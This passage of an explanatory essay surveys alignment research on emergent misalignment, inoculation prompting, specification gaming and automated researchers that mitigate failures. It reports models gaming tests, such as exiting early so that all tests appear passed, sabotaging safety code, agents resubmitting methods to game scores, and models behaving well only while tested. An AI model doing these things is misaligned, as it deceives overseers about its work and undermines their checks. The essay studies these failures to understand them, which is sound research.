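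Like the toy model that led to sparse autoencoders, these organisms were easy for others to work with. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) follows Turner's recipe with three other models, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses the extreme-sports data.

In both studies the researchers had supplied the bad answers themselves. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could become misaligned through ordinary training. In November 2025 they reported on a model they had trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and the training strengthens the ones that score well. The tasks were real coding problems from Anthropic's production training, and they had loopholes that allowed reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, the model could end the program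 early with a signal that made every test appear to have passed.

Once the model had learned to cheat in this way, it also misbehaved elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misconduct remained in tasks where it acted on its own.

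The rates of 20, 40 and 12 per cent come from different tests, so comparing them would not reveal whether the failure is getting worse. In each study, training on one narrow kind of misconduct changed the model's general behaviour. MacDiarmid's setting is the most realistic but still partly arranged, because the researchers first taught the model about the loopholes through documents or a prompt.

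### A remedy hidden in the original experiment

Betley's educational comparison suggested a possible remedy. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique in which researchers add to the training examples an instruction to show the trait they want to avoid, then remove the instruction after training.

Their simplest demonstration used maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns to use both Spanish and capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, though it still often used capitals.

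For emergent misalignment, they used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and a new set of examples that merely expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the insecure-code setting, the model still wrote insecure code. A more specific instruction, telling the model that its code often had a subtle error, also reduced the broader misalignment. A similarly worded control instruction that did not mention errors had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

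Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. The usual training rule gives a rough estimate of this effect. One training step pushes up the score of the next word in a training answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. If the sentence about being evil raises the probability of a line of insecure code from 0.1 to 0.7, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

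Tan and colleagues tested the idea by first training a model to associate an assistant called Alice with answering in capitals and one called Bob with answering in Spanish. An instruction that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after this training. This is good evidence that the instruction has to make the model expect the trait. It doesn't show that surprise is the whole explanation, and they say that some of their results remain mysterious.

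On this account, the educational requests in Betley's experiment had also been an inoculation. They gave an innocent reason for the flawed code, so the model learned less from it about its own character. Researchers had returned to Betley's result after eight months and found something new in it, much as Einstein and Bose did with Planck's law.

The remedy sometimes had to be changed to fit a new case. When Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only if a request contained a special string of characters, the sentence about an evil assistant was much less effective. They had to write instead that the assistant was evil only when the request contained an unusual token, though they didn't need to know which one. A case-based reasoner would call this adaptation, and it required some understanding of why the original sentence had worked.

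Tan's training answers were fixed in advance, but in MacDiarmid's reinforcement learning the model wrote its own. His group therefore put the instruction in front of the tasks the model was attempting, telling it that cheating was acceptable in this setting. Misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model cheated more than 99 per cent of the time. The instruction weakened the link between cheating and wider misconduct, but Anthropic would still need another remedy for the cheating itself to get code that works.

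### Prompts that bring the misconduct back

Tan and colleagues had noticed that their inoculated model could still become broadly misaligned if someone told it, after training, that it wrote insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with three common remedies: inoculation, diluting the bad examples with harmless ones, and training on good behaviour afterwards. Models that looked safe in standard tests misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data.

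The resemblance can be crude. *Inoculation Adapters* reports that a model inoculated with the sentence about an evil assistant may also misbehave when told "You are not a malicious, evil assistant," or after a harmless remark that contains the words "evil" and "good". The model evidently treats a sentence and its negation as similar, though a person would see them as opposites, so an engineer who tests only the prompts that seem similar to her will miss some of the dangerous ones.

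Researchers have since tried to fix the flaws in this repair. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and finds substantially fewer unexpected triggers. One variant kept more of the desired behaviour but reduced the triggers by less. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and builds it around an invented word. Every test prompt containing the word still increased misalignment. Replacing the word with ordinary English synonyms often had the same effect, though its strength varied a lot between training runs. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* describes a more direct approach that restores the original instruction and trains the model to answer as if the instruction were absent.

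*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how well researchers understand the failure itself. It confirms that narrow training can cause misalignment but calls the effect brittle. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this recovery depended on the good and bad examples having different lengths. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned again and repeat the cycle. The quick recovery would therefore have been misleading as a solved case, because it mostly reflected the difference in lengths.

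The usual measure also combines different kinds of misbehaviour into one rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a test that measures eight types of behaviour separately, each against a matched harmless control. Models with similar overall rates can differ a good deal in what they do wrong. Suppose one model misbehaves 80 per cent of the time on two of the eight types and never on the rest, while another misbehaves 20 per cent of the time on all eight. Both average 20 per cent, but a remedy for the first might do little for the second.

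Emergent misalignment is therefore a well-demonstrated failure with a partial remedy. Researchers could not solve it by agreeing that it is solved, just as phrenologists could not make their skull readings true by agreeing on them.

### A public list of loopholes

Reward hacking was an old problem by 2025. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, gathered examples from several lists into a public spreadsheet, which she described in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student gets good marks by copying someone else's homework. The spreadsheet includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are just poor, and anyone can submit an example.

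Entries typically give the intended goal, the goal the designers specified, what the system did, and the source. In one from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm wanted a simulated bicycle to ride to a target. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. A circle that took it 30 metres closer and then 30 metres further away would earn it 30 points each time round, without it ever having to reach the target.

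An engineer can learn a lot from this before she writes her own reward. The list also covers systems that have little in common with hers. In 2013 Westley Weimer described a program called GenProg, which repaired faulty software by trying random changes and keeping the ones that passed more tests. One test compared the software's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and had the software output nothing, so the two matched. GenProg used no language model and had no notion of cheating, but it exploited the same weakness as MacDiarmid's model, which twelve years later made tests report a success that had not happened.

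But the engineer may not find that entry. She can easily search the spreadsheet for words such as "bicycle" or "robot", but these are the kind of surface features that misled novices in the physics sorting experiments. If she is training a language model to write code, she has to know to look for a test the system can tamper with.

When she finds a case, she still needs to know what to do about it. A remedy for the bicycle exists. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed this example and proved that a certain kind of extra reward never changes which behaviour is best. Leaving aside any discounting of later rewards, the extra reward for a step from state *s* to state *s*′ has to be

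*F* = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ is any score for states, such as minus the distance to the target. When the bicycle returns to where it started, the gains and losses cancel, so a circle is worth 30 − 30 = 0.

In another entry, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors, and the robot learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. This case resembles the bicycle case, since both involve a small vehicle with a badly chosen reward, but the bicycle remedy would not help because the owner needed another sensor. To see this, a reader has to know why the bicycle remedy worked, and the list's basic description of a case has no place for that.

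The original source for an example of specification gaming sometimes includes a remedy. One entry in *specification gaming examples in ai* is about an agent playing a video game simulated by a neural network. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting fireballs. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built the system, made the simulation less predictable so that its flaws were harder to exploit. If the entries included such remedies, researchers could use the collection to find solutions as well as warnings.

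The list also omits contrast cases, the many similar rewards that caused no trouble, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a type of reward fails. Similarly, Johnny could not have learned to recognise swans if his father had shown him only birds that were not swans.

### Automated researchers with a library of remedies

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a system that did start from recorded remedies. They gave agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce, one at a time. The failures included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

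Before the agents proposed anything, four others surveyed the published methods. Each survey entry explained a method's main idea, when it would or wouldn't help, and how to reproduce it step by step. Five agents then worked on the same failure in parallel, sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor to improve a small open model.

The score for each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

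closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents had three to five tests for each failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. For two tests with results of 0.64 and 0.16, the geometric mean is √(0.64 × 0.16) = 0.32, lower than the ordinary average of 0.40. If any result is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so a method can't succeed by doing well on only one test.

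For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, the trained models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check could rule out a collapse in ability but not show that nothing had changed.

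The paper does show that the agents adapted earlier methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals trained the model on the answers it gave when the user applied no pressure, an approach that built on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. For jailbreaks, they combined safety training with a published method for editing the internal direction associated with refusing requests.

The agents' best method against deception adapted an earlier one. Researchers had reduced such failures by training a model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The agents saw a risk that this would teach the model to contradict whatever it read, so they added pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one. The best human proposal for the same failure also adapted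 the earlier method, with different safeguards.

It is harder to say how much the recorded methods helped. In one comparison on sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 20.7 per cent of the gap without a survey and 29.4 per cent with one. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than the difference between these two figures. The agents had probably also learned about many of these methods in training, so they would still have known those cases without the survey.

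Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures they worked on. The comparison is weak, as Chen and colleagues say, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

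Staying close to precedent was not always best either. When a judge rejected proposals that seemed too predictable, the winning method for power seeking did much better in open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse.

Further experiments on sycophancy tested which part of a remedy mattered:

| What the agents could change | Largest share of the gap closed |
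|---|---|
| Choice of public training examples | 6.0% |
| Training examples of any kind | 4.5% |
| Any examples, plus training towards a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything the main study allowed | 26.4% |

A record that kept the training examples but not the training method would have lost most of the benefit. The results come from single runs on one failure, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

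The number of tests the agents worked on also mattered. When they tried to improve results on only one test of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing, their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. It closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on another test and widened the gap on a third by 11.9 per cent. Gick and Holyoak found something similar with people, who transferred a solution more readily after comparing two stories than after reading one.

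The agents sometimes gamed the specification themselves. Monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported as results came from a cheating attempt.

### More capable systems

Researchers study small models partly because they hope to learn how to prevent failures in much more capable ones. The best reason for this hope is that the same mechanism can cause failures in systems of very different ability. GenProg and MacDiarmid's model had almost nothing in common except a test they could get round, and any system that learns from a score has some incentive to exploit flaws in the scoring. Emergent misalignment has appeared in a model with half a billion parameters and in some of the strongest models of 2025.

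The evidence about remedies is weaker. A model 4.7 times as large as one with a few billion parameters is still small. In a more ambitious experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 per cent on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 examples, but Sonnet was optimising the score on this same kind of test. It also searched for a remedy on the Opus model itself, so the experiment doesn't show that a remedy developed on a weak model will work on a strong one.

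The cases are also artificial, which makes transfer less likely. Most model organisms learn from examples that are nearly all bad, or from hints about where the loopholes are. A remedy may depend on such details, as the quick recovery from emergent misalignment depended on the length of the examples.

More capable models may also fail in ways that weaker ones could not. For example, a model that recognises a test can behave well only until the test ends. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made a model more likely to notice it was being tested. They also point out that some failures may appear only after days of independent work, and that others may have been too rare in weaker models for anyone to write a test for them. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge faced a similar problem, but they had the record of the Wheeling bridge to consult.

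Automating the research doesn't remove the difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks without a clear standard of success, where a convincing result may contain an error that neither people nor AI agents notice. Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If five reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing an error, all five will miss it about 0.2 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they have the same blind spot. Agents that learned from the same literature or run on the same language model may well share blind spots.

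On this evidence, an old failure is a better guide to what to test in a new model than to how to fix it. An unnecessary warning leads only to an extra test, but a remedy that only seems to work can lead a company to release an unsafe model. The old remedies are still worth trying first if researchers check them again on the new model, using both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the original training.

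Researchers could also measure how good the warnings are. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems from what people knew about the previous one. Researchers could do the same with the cases they already have, writing down which recorded failures they expect in a new model and how often before it is ready, then comparing their predictions with the results. They should include some failures they expect not to recur, because predicting every failure for every model would never miss one but wouldn't help them decide where to look.
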